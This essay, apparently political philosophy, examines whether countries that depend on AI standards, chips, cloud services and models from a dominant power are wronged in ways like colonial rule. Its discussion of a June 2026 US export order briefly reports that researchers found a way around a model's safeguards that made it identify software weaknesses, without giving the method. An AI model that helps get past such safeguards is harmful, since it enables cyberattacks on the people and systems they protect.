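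The rest of the European standards work is late. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the joint committee and 35 in preparation. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May, and a cybersecurity standard is due for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

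CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by publishing some AI standards without the usual final vote if national members respond favourably to a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the committee will deal with members' comments in the next version. By then firms will have built their procedures around the current one. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies, some of them American. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these bodies work. Even inside the EU, it is hard for the public to find out who wrote rules that will have legal effect.

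The United States had no federal equivalent of the AI Act in the autumn of 2026. Its standards policy relies on firms, with government support. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it said the centre would help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. A White House plan the next month proposed exporting American chips, models, applications and standards to allies as a package. China leaves less to firms. In 2024 its ministries set a target of more than fifty new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, along with Chinese participation in more than twenty international ones. China has since proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai.

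Firms can also establish a standard before any committee meets. In November 2024 the American company Anthropic published a protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools and databases. Its competitors OpenAI and Google announced support within about five months, and the growing number of compatible tools gave others a reason to adopt it. Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation in December 2025. The transfer limits what any one firm can do with the protocol, but it is no easier for a developer in Kenya to persuade everyone to use something else.

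### Whether anyone wrongs the followers

A defender of common standards can argue that those who follow them have no grounds for complaint, because they are better off. For example, ISO committees agreed on standard sizes for shipping containers in the 1960s, and ports that had no say gained much cheaper trade. The eight-foot width suited American roads, but two European pallets do not quite fit end to end across the inside, so European shippers waste space. Even so, few of them would want to go back to loading sacks by hand.

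In the ten-state example, the defender of A is right that each follower gets 12 points under A and would get only 8 if every state used a different standard. The followers can still object that B would have given them 17. As with colonial rule, much depends on which alternative A is compared with. But it would be unfair to compare every standard with the one that suits the complainer best. If A had suited five states and B the other five, any common standard would have fitted half of them badly, and those states could not claim to be wronged merely because the choice went against them.

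They could still object to how the choice was made, or to who pays for it. Grewal asks who should pay for teaching the world English. The Swiss economist François Grin estimated in 2005 that Britain gained at least €10 billion a year from the position of English, partly because its schools could spend less on teaching foreign languages. The figure is rough, but it is plausible that people who are spared the effort of learning a foreign language should help to pay for those who have to learn one.

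It is harder to say who, if anyone, does wrong. When some states write the rules and plan for others to join later, as with the investment agreement, Ypi's demand for an equal part in making common rules applies fairly directly, because the drafters could have invited the others and chose not to.

A standard may have an owner, as Microsoft Word does. Grewal observes that the owner has great power over people's daily work although nobody elected it. The complaint of domination seems to fit this case, because the owner can change the standard or its price at will. It does not fit gold or English, because domination requires someone in the position of a master, and these standards may have no one in that position. Grewal thinks English may already be past a "threshold of inevitability", so that people would go on using it with each other even if the United States disappeared.

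The American political theorist Iris Marion Young wrote about harms like these, which many people produce together while following accepted rules. She thought everyone who contributes to such harms shares responsibility for changing the arrangement, even if no one is to blame for it. A Korean student does not wrong Portuguese speakers by learning English. But a state that gains most from a standard may do wrong if it blocks a cheap converter or pressures followers who try to agree on an alternative. Followers' governments may also be partly responsible if they could have afforded to send someone to the standards committee but did not.

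People whose country follows standards set elsewhere usually have a weaker complaint than people under foreign rule. Their officials still answer to them, and Renzo thinks that a country makes its own choice even when it gives in to a threat, while most standards involve less pressure than that. The complaint grows stronger as more areas of policy come under standards that their government had no part in writing and cannot realistically refuse.

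Grewal proposes letting states opt out of international rules openly, perhaps at some disadvantage to themselves. He points out that poor countries must now accept much stricter rules on intellectual property than rich countries faced when they were developing. Switzerland, for example, did not grant patents on medicines themselves until the late 1970s, when it already had a large drug industry.

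An opt-out is useful only to a state that has another option. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, asks whether each commitment to a technology leaves a workable alternative, and notes that proprietary interfaces make switching more expensive. A small state could hardly keep an alternative ready for every AI standard, but several might share the cost. The African Organisation for Standardisation, founded in 1977, already prepares common standards for its member states. It could help them agree on a position before ISO votes, as European countries often do, though its members would still need engineers who can spend years on a draft.

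## How an AI leader can control other countries' options

Most countries get advanced AI through chips, computers and software that foreign firms supply and foreign governments regulate. These supplies can be cut off, whereas nobody can take a published standard away from a country that already uses it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, a figure from an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By most estimates the American share is several times larger than China's. Since the cost of building a leading model at least doubles each year, hardly any other state can expect to catch up.

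How much control this gives an AI leader depends on who can cut off a supply and how long a dependent state would need to replace it. A country can keep a chip it has bought, but it usually reaches a model over the internet, so the provider can cut off access.

### Chips and cloud services

The US government decides who may buy the best AI chips, even those made in Taiwan, because its export rules cover chips that rely on American designs or tools. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule took effect four days later. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that American officials see a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. The worry is mainly about China, and it has some basis.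 In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

However, the rule exempts recipients headquartered in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An American company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company doing the same has to apply for one.

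A ban on chips works slowly because the chips a country already has keep working, but replacing the supplier would take even longer. Chinese firms, the main alternative, have had trouble making enough chips for China itself. A factory for the most advanced chips takes years to build, and only a few companies know how to run one. Most dependent states would probably need American-controlled chips for at least another decade.

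Cloud customers rent computers in someone else's data centre, and the operator decides whom to serve. The largest operators are American, but the November rule gives Washington a say over foreign operators too. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using chips remotely. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a foreign company that runs a data centre outside the United States on American-controlled chips needs a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing to firms with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to fewer than 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Data centres that were already serving such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

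BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, so its legal authority for the change is uncertain. But few operators will risk their supply of chips to test it. Malaysia's government may be willing to let a local data centre serve a Chinese customer, but the data centre now needs American permission too. A state that wanted to move its records and programs to another cloud provider would probably need months or years, since programmers often write software for one provider's tools.

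### The order of June 2026

Access to a model can end much faster, because the model usually stays on the provider's computers. The provider decides who may use it unless its government intervenes, as the US government did in June 2026. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes that intervention as the first export control to target specific AI models.

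On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only about 50 trusted organizations could use it, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

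The government cited national security, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify weaknesses in software. Some reports tied the order to fears that a group linked to China would use the same method, but that claim rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

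Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow, that the weaknesses it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no safeguard is perfect, so a government that withdrew every model with a flaw like this would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that eight other models, some much weaker, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

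Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It had also warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, so officials had some reason to take a gap in them seriously. But the order was broader than the stated risk, because it cut off British and Canadian users over a danger from China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the danger from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

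On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. These promises give foreign customers no assurance against another order.

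Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and Anthropic said at the end of June that it was still discussing access for foreign partners with the US government. In September Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, published a letter saying that no organization outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The licence requirement for the Mythos models had already ended, so this restriction apparently rested on an understanding between the company and the US government. Such an understanding is harder to challenge than a formal order like the one in June, which a customer with employees in Canada took to an American court within weeks.

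### How other governments responded

Some Europeans had long feared that Washington held a "kill switch" for their technology. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes the shutdown as the first time Washington had effectively used one. Britain and the European Union both asked for exemptions, according to Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain had "zero chance" of getting one, a phrase that City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces to a single unnamed source in the Telegraph. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for one ally, and Fable 5 came back when they lifted it for everyone.

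In August the Financial Times reported that the British government had ordered an urgent review of what the economy would lose without new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government source told the paper that even a few weeks without them would do damage. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the report, *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, former National Cyber Security Centre head Ciaran Martin was somewhat encouraged that Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. But he warned that the United States could use access to AI as leverage.

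Martin's encouragement may not last, since a company can learn to check its customers' nationality, and Mythos 5 went back only to American organizations. The British institute then faced a similar problem when, as Bloomberg reported in September, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats this as a success for the British government. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that anyone who relies on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

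An individual customer can often change models in an afternoon. Companies that have built a model into their products need longer, and The National Law Review advises them to check their data rules, promises to customers and regulators' requirements first. That could take a bank or a hospital months. In June, customers could at least move to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors. An order covering every leading American model would leave them mainly with Chinese models and a few European ones.

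### Rules of use, values and skills

Providers also decide what customers may do with a model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that look like hacking. While the June order was in force, Anthropic worked with the US government on a stricter classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. A programmer in Nairobi therefore got a more restrictive product because of talks between an American company and the American government.

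Customers in the United States are subject to the same classifier, and some rule like it is probably necessary. But Americans who dislike the result can vote for a different government. Foreign customers can change providers, which helps less if the providers adopt similar rules. Anthropic is already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common method for judging such flaws.

Developers also influence a model's values and languages through the texts they train it on and the answers they reward. Governments may influence them too. China requires its public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it did not answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the American company Perplexity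 could retrain it and, about a month later, release a version that answered such questions. Only the owner can retrain a closed model in this way.

Some governments support models in their own languages. *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, mentions Sarvam AI and BharatGen in India, and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION's makers have built versions of it on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They can apparently switch to a different base model within months, but they still need someone else to supply it.

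A dependent state loses skills when its hospitals, ministries and firms let foreign software do work that their staff used to do, even though nobody in the AI leader decides that it should. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in about 22 percent of patients, compared with 28 percent before AI arrived. They were busier in the later period, which may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that lost its AI service might do worse than if it had never had one.

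Switching suppliers would not repair this kind of loss, because training a doctor or an engineer takes years. The loss also weakens a state in negotiations, since a ministry without its own experts can hardly judge whether an alternative would work. This would be a milder case of what Memmi described in colonies, where the colonized lost the habit of governing.

### Sovereign AI programmes and American exports

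Many governments have responded with sovereign AI programmes, which are state-backed plans to build AI at home. According to UDN, CNAS had counted 184 of them in 67 countries and the European Union by the middle of 2026, including 41 new that year. The programmes vary widely in size. Britain has set aside £1.1 billion for hardware and £500 million for a fund to invest in its own AI companies, which together would be a small part of one American cloud company's yearly spending.

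Few of these programmes end dependence on foreign suppliers. UDN cites an estimate by the market research firm Counterpoint that 92 percent of sovereign language models used Nvidia chips in training. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports a finding by Stanford University researchers that the "sovereign" products Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments often repackage dependence on American technology. The buyer gains control over where the computers are and whose law applies, but not over the technology itself.

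Control over location is still useful because local courts can then protect local people's records. But the June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so it would have applied equally to a copy of Fable 5 in a data centre in Abu Dhabi and one in Virginia. The United Arab Emirates, which is building a large AI centre with OpenAI and Nvidia, would have to consider this risk.

The US government encourages such sales. An executive order of July 2025 put the Commerce Department in charge of the White House plan to export American AI as a package. BIS, which is part of that department, said in its November announcement that the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The department therefore both encourages other countries to rely on American AI and decides when to withhold it.

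These aims conflict, which protects customers to some extent. Each time Washington cuts off supply, foreign buyers have more reason to look elsewhere. Several news outlets thought this helped to end the June order, though no official said so. In September the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europe must not depend on American giants for its software. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, told The Economist that within five to ten years the EU might spend about €1 trillion a year to use AI models. If nothing changes, he expects most of it to go to American cloud companies. Mensch has a commercial interest in this estimate because Mistral sells an alternative, but even a much smaller sum would give Europeans a reason to build their own AI.

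### Open-weight models and Chinese plans

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run it, and nobody can take the copies back. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

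These figures overstate the gap for ordinary customers, because the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and a foreign customer of Fable 5 doesn't get that version. An open model may already be good enough for translating documents or writing routine software. Defending a power grid against attackers who have better models is harder, and losing access to the best models would matter most there.

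A state that uses an open-weight model still depends on foreign chips, since a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, needs expensive servers. China could also stop its companies from publishing new versions. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai in July about limiting foreign use of the country's best models. They had not reached a decision, but the limits might cover open-weight models too. China could not recall models already on other countries' computers, but a state with an old copy would gradually fall behind, as it would with old chips.

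Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a precaution, along with negotiated guarantees of access, computing shared between neighbouring countries, and training for local experts. They also point out that most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A dependent state can fix those without an advanced model.

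## Whether the objections to foreign rule apply to an AI leader that does not govern

An AI leader can stop a service that another country's hospitals rely on, but it does not send a governor or command the police there. Anyone who uses the arguments against empire to criticize its position has to show that those arguments still apply when the foreigners do not govern.

### The leader's defence

An AI leader does not make laws for other countries. A health minister who buys an American model still answers to her own voters, who can remove her if it works badly. The leader also sells technology that poor countries badly need. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, warned that developing countries were falling behind in their use of AI. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports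 at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he urged them to adopt it especially in health care, education, energy, farming and public services. He also announced a Peace Corps programme to help install it and a World Bank fund to help countries that have trouble adopting it. Any country may refuse and keep what it had before. We don't normally think that an inventor wrongs his neighbours by offering to sell them his invention.

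Defenders also argue that a country can be independent without a home-grown AI industry. Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", which allows for buying it from Americans. Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, goes further in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He expects governments that each build their own cloud and their own model to spend billions on small copies of last year's technology. He points out that the United States had no national champion to make the equipment when the world moved to 5G mobile networks. American companies bought it from allies and built the software that runs on top.

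Much of this is right. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some scholars think total AI sovereignty is an illusion, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* expects countries that use AI widely and negotiate well to renew their sovereignty rather than lose it. The 5G comparison is weaker, because the main sellers were competing Swedish and Finnish companies, and neither Sweden nor Finland could put pressure on the United States. Most buyers of American AI face a supplier much stronger than they are. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* points out that neither Kratsios nor Helberg tells these buyers what assurance they have that the supply will last. Helberg's essay appeared eleven days after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreigner.

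### Four cases

Imagine a democracy of five million people that buys AI for its clinics, schools and ministries from firms in an AI leader. As with Sweden's takeover of Canada, assume that the outsiders do their work well, so that the country is better off with the AI than without it. Only the leader's control changes from one case to the next:

1. Replaceable supplier: firms in several countries sell services of similar quality, and the ministries could switch within a month.
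2. Sole supplier: only the leader's firms can provide the service, and its government could cut it off in an evening. It asks for nothing and has no plans to do so. A replacement would take ten years.
3. Supplier with conditions: the leader will continue the service only if the country repeals its privacy law and drops a tax on foreign technology firms.
4. Deciding model: the ministries let the leader's model decide who receives benefits and how to divide the health budget. Officials sign what it recommends, because none of them can check it any more.

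The first case already describes simple uses such as translation. The order of June 2026 showed that the most capable models come close to the second. Something like the third occurred in April 2026, when Helberg went to Brussels and called the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts large online platforms, the biggest point of friction with the United States. Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026) quotes him as saying earlier that Europe belonged in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of chips and AI, and that the question was whether Brussels would "let it show up". He hinted at a condition but did not formally set one. According to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the coalition now includes the EU. The fourth case is still mostly imaginary, though Singh and Sengupta report that the United Arab Emirates, working with Microsoft, wants to have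 the first fully "AI-native government" by 2027.

The table shows how strong an objection each account of colonial wrong supports.

| Account | Replaceable supplier | Sole supplier | Supplier with conditions | Deciding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | None | Only the risk of a cut-off | Depends on what the conditions do | None if it decides well |
| Unequal terms | None | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
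| Making institutions | None | Weak | Weak, unless the conditions multiply | Strong |
| Recognition | Weak | Depends on the leader's attitude | Depends on the leader's attitude | Moderate |
| Domination | None | Strong | Strong | Strong |

### While the country still makes its own laws

Hardly any objection to foreign rule applies to a replaceable AI supplier, because the country can stop using it. A foreign model can still offend people. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea governs, as disputed between Korea and Japan. This contradicted the South Korean government and encouraged Koreans to build their own models. The answer was accurate, since Japan does claim the islets, and Koreans were free to use another model.

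Once only one supplier remains, an instrumentalist has to count the risk of losing it. If a cut-off would kill a hundred people and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, she would weigh an average of two deaths a year against the lives the service saves. The country still gains by assumption, so she finds no wrong. She might object more strongly if the leader refused to sell a medical model abroad to protect its own firms, because she counts foreign patients equally.

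The country has a better complaint under Ypi's demand for an equal part in making common rules. For example, Washington alone wrote the November 2026 rule that binds Malaysian data centres. But that rule governs one trade, and Malaysians still make the rest of their laws, so their complaint is narrower than a colony's.

The complaint of domination is the clearest, because it concerns a power that the leader need not use. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, proposes "antipower" as the remedy, meaning people's ability to hold algorithms and their makers to account. Refusing to sell something can also be interference, depending on the circumstances, according to the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of the idea of domination. A pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient, whereas a friend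 who stops lending you his car leaves you free to walk. A sole supplier of hospital software that stops selling is in much the same position as the pharmacist, particularly if the hospitals dismissed their own specialists because they expected the service to continue.

The leader could promise never to cut off the supply, but such promises are hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why, in discussing how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The same reasons apply to dependent states. A later government may not want to keep the promise, and a leader that has become much stronger may no longer care about the damage to its reputation from breaking its word. The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make the harm very difficult or impossible to carry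 out. For a dependent state, the nearest equivalent would be a copy of the model on its own computers, which nobody abroad could switch off.

When the leader attaches conditions, it uses this power. An instrumentalist judges the conditions by what they require, and may welcome one that makes a government release jailed journalists. Ypi objects to bargains that exploit dependence, whatever they require. Renzo's account supports this objection less than one might expect, because he thinks a country that yields to a threat still makes its own choice, and it can still repeal the privacy law. This view is harder to defend as the conditions multiply. Egypt's ministers, for example, signed their agreements one at a time until outsiders controlled the budget.

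Agrawal and Buchanan intend their account to cover cases without formal rule, including outside former colonies. But the AI leader may not hold the belief they condemn. For example, a trade official who wants another country to end a tax on American firms may think the finance minister who designed it is extremely competent.

Accounts based on coercive law are weak in these cases because they explain who may make the rules that a state enforces on everyone. Stilz uses "state" for any political form that allows "binding collective rule-setting and centralized enforcement", and she defends an interest in making institutions of that kind. The five million citizens still make their own institutions, using foreign software and sometimes under foreign pressure.

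### When the leader's model decides

Suppose a woman applies for home care for her disabled son. The leader's model rejects her application, and an official signs the rejection letter. She appeals, but the appeal panel consults the same model. She cannot apply to a different ministry, and if she withholds her taxes in protest, her own country's courts will fine her. The firm that runs the model then updates it, and several thousand families gain or lose their care overnight.

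The model's decisions now do most of what a law does. They settle what people are entitled to, apply to everyone, and are enforced by officials. The leader needs no police in the country, because its firm sets the rules and the country's own government enforces them. France governed Morocco in a similar way when the sultan signed decrees that French officials had drafted. Moroccans could at least read the decrees, whereas nobody can read a rule about home care in a model's weights. The firm can also change that rule without anyone's signature.

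Both Stilz and Renzo therefore have a strong objection. The citizens still pay for the care system and obey its decisions, but people elsewhere determine those decisions, a situation Renzo compared to hypnosis. Ypi can object that the citizens have no equal part in running an arrangement that governs them. An instrumentalist still has no complaint if the decisions are good. But Mill's doubts about foreign officials apply equally to a firm that trains its model mostly on foreign texts and answers to foreign shareholders.

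The insult is less clear when the leader is an AI that does not govern. A government that hands its decisions to a model may suggest that its own people cannot make them, but a doctor who relies on a better scanner has not insulted anyone. The greater danger is the loss of ability that Memmi described, which would leave people really needing the model.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's standard to a far more capable AI than any in these cases. Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. Some people may not mind being dominated in this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an article by Morgan Luck whose subtitle suggests that domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". But even someone who would accept a friendly AI that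 nobody controlled should hesitate here, because a firm and a foreign government control this AI.

A ministry can use a foreign model without reaching this point. To tell the difference, it helps to ask Tran's question about workable alternatives, and also whether evidence of a mistake can reach someone with the authority to order a correction. South Centre's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Good Governance* (2026) recommends that local staff be able to maintain critical public systems, so that public services do not depend on the decisions of foreign companies. A country that met these conditions would be more like medieval Genoa, which hired a foreign governor and could replace him. It would have to keep meeting them because, as Singh and Sengupta warn, repeated updates can gradually change the behaviour of a model that a state controlled at the start.

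### Small states and large neighbours

Domination is the only account with a strong objection to the sole supplier, but it may also condemn relationships that most people accept. Small states have long lived beside countries that could ruin them. Lesotho lies entirely inside South Africa, and few people think South Africa wrongs it by surrounding it. New Zealand's government depends on foreign companies for its digital systems. Jones (2026) describes the country's sovereignty as "corroded" in the title of *Big Tech and Small States*, but most New Zealanders would be surprised to hear that they live under something like colonial rule. Dependence on AI isn't limited to small states. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, call it the N-2 problem, because on the usual view every state except the United States and China depends on one or both of them. A complaint shared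 by so many states may seem too common to be serious.

But a complaint can be both common and serious, as wives' complaint about their legal subjection to their husbands once was. Lesotho's history also shows why unused power matters. In January 1986 South Africa's apartheid government all but closed the border because Lesotho sheltered members of the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid. Within three weeks soldiers had overthrown Lesotho's government, and the new one sent the exiles away. Lesotho could not get rid of its neighbour, but legal rights can make a neighbour's power less arbitrary, to the extent that they are enforced. For example, the UN convention on the law of the sea, adopted in 1982, gives landlocked states a right of access to the sea and of transit through their neighbours.

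Small states can also have something that the stronger side needs. Lesotho now sells South Africa much of the water that Johannesburg uses. Singh and Sengupta similarly argue that no country is self-sufficient in AI. The United States imports critical minerals from its partners, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips that American firms design. This dependence helps Taiwan and South Korea, but it does little for a country that makes none of the parts.

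Dependence on AI may also be harder to escape than most other kinds. A small state that relies on a neighbour's port can build a road to another one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that middle-sized countries will never catch up if AI systems become able to improve themselves rapidly and building them still takes enormous amounts of power and money. That may not happen. Even so, the same few suppliers could serve a country's hospitals, tax office and schools at once, so losing access to them could disrupt more public services than losing access to a port.

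The objection therefore defeats the claim that relying on a sole supplier is a form of colonial rule, but not the more modest claim that dependent states are entitled to rules limiting when the leader may cut them off. Consensus Drift proposes something similar, an assurance that would outlast elections but would not oblige the United States to supply a country that became its enemy.

### Power without a governor

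A defender of the leader can also say that, unlike colonial rule, this arrangement has no colonizers. A firm sells the AI, a ministry buys it, and an export office occasionally refuses a licence, but none of them governs the country. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* criticizes writers who use "empire" to mean any centralized and overwhelming power, and calls for more attention to the comprador, the local middleman who profits by working for foreign interests. In the deciding model, the ministers who gave up checking the leader's decisions may well bear most of the blame.

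Some recent writing stretches the word too far. Appleton (2025), in *Algorithmic Empire and the New Digital Colonialism*, argues for a right to "technological self-determination" against the American, European and Chinese ways of governing AI, which he thinks constrain what other states can decide. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) draws a comparison with the overthrow of Hawaii's monarchy. It finds that Brazil's AI bill takes so much from the EU's AI Act that it is unclear "how much of 'Brazil' is left". But Brazil's legislators can amend their bill, a choice Hawaii's queen did not have.

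Yew and colleagues make a more useful comparison, to the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. They admit that the cases differ, because the oil companies came to get a resource, while AI companies offer to provide one. The concessions still show how a company can control a country's choices without governing it. In 1951 Iran nationalized the industry that a British company, mostly owned by the British government, had run under a concession. The British technicians left, other companies would not buy the oil, and exports almost stopped. Two years later Britain and the United States helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister who had led the nationalization.

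A people can have a complaint against someone who controls its choices even if he holds no office. In the case of the sole supplier, the US government clearly has that power, since one of its departments withdrew two models in June and later allowed them back. The firms also have power of their own, and *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* calls the largest ones "quasi-sovereigns" over AI because their claim to legitimate authority is questionable. In the case of the deciding model, whoever can change its decisions has the power. If the model runs on a foreign firm's computers, the firm can change them. If the ministry runs an old open-weight model on its own machines and never updates it, no outsider can. The woman who applied for home care would still have a serious complaint, because nobody could explain or correct the refusal. But her complaint would be against her own government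 for failing to govern, and the AI leader could fairly say that it had no part in the decision.

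## Whether freely chosen dependence on a foreign AI provider can wrong a people

An AI leader can answer most of these complaints by pointing out that the five million citizens agreed to the arrangement and that nobody used force against them. Their ministers compared the offers, their parliament approved the money, and at the next election they could have backed a party that promised to cancel the contracts. If they now find it hard to do without the service, that is the result of their own choice. Consent distinguishes surgery from assault, and people objected to colonial rule partly because nobody had asked them.

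### What a valid agreement needs

Consent has this effect only under certain conditions, and a people's consent has to meet more of them than a patient's. At least four seem necessary:

1. Real alternatives: the people could have refused without disaster, or the other side did not exploit the fact that it couldn't.
2. Knowledge: it understood the terms, including who could change them.
3. Authority: those who signed had the right to bind the people, including citizens too young to vote and those not yet born.
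4. A way back: the people can end the arrangement at a bearable cost.

An agreement made in great need can still be valid. A patient with appendicitis validly consents to surgery even if the town has only one surgeon. But need makes agreement weaker evidence that the terms are fair. In 1903 an English court decided the case of a tug master who had told a ship in danger "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master accepted, but the court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200. A country with only one possible AI provider can likewise make a valid agreement, but its signature does not show that the terms were fair.

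The June 2026 order showed that some customers had understood little about their position. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts. Those contracts were with a company, not with the government that ended the service. A careful lawyer might have foreseen this risk, but since June anyone can, so a country that signs now has less excuse for overlooking it.

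The label "sovereign" can mislead buyers too, because the word has several meanings. Yew and colleagues take four from earlier scholarship: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside authorities, and recognition by other states. A minister who has bought a "sovereign" data centre can tell parliament that the country now has sovereign AI and be right in one sense, but neither she nor the seller has much reason to explain the others.

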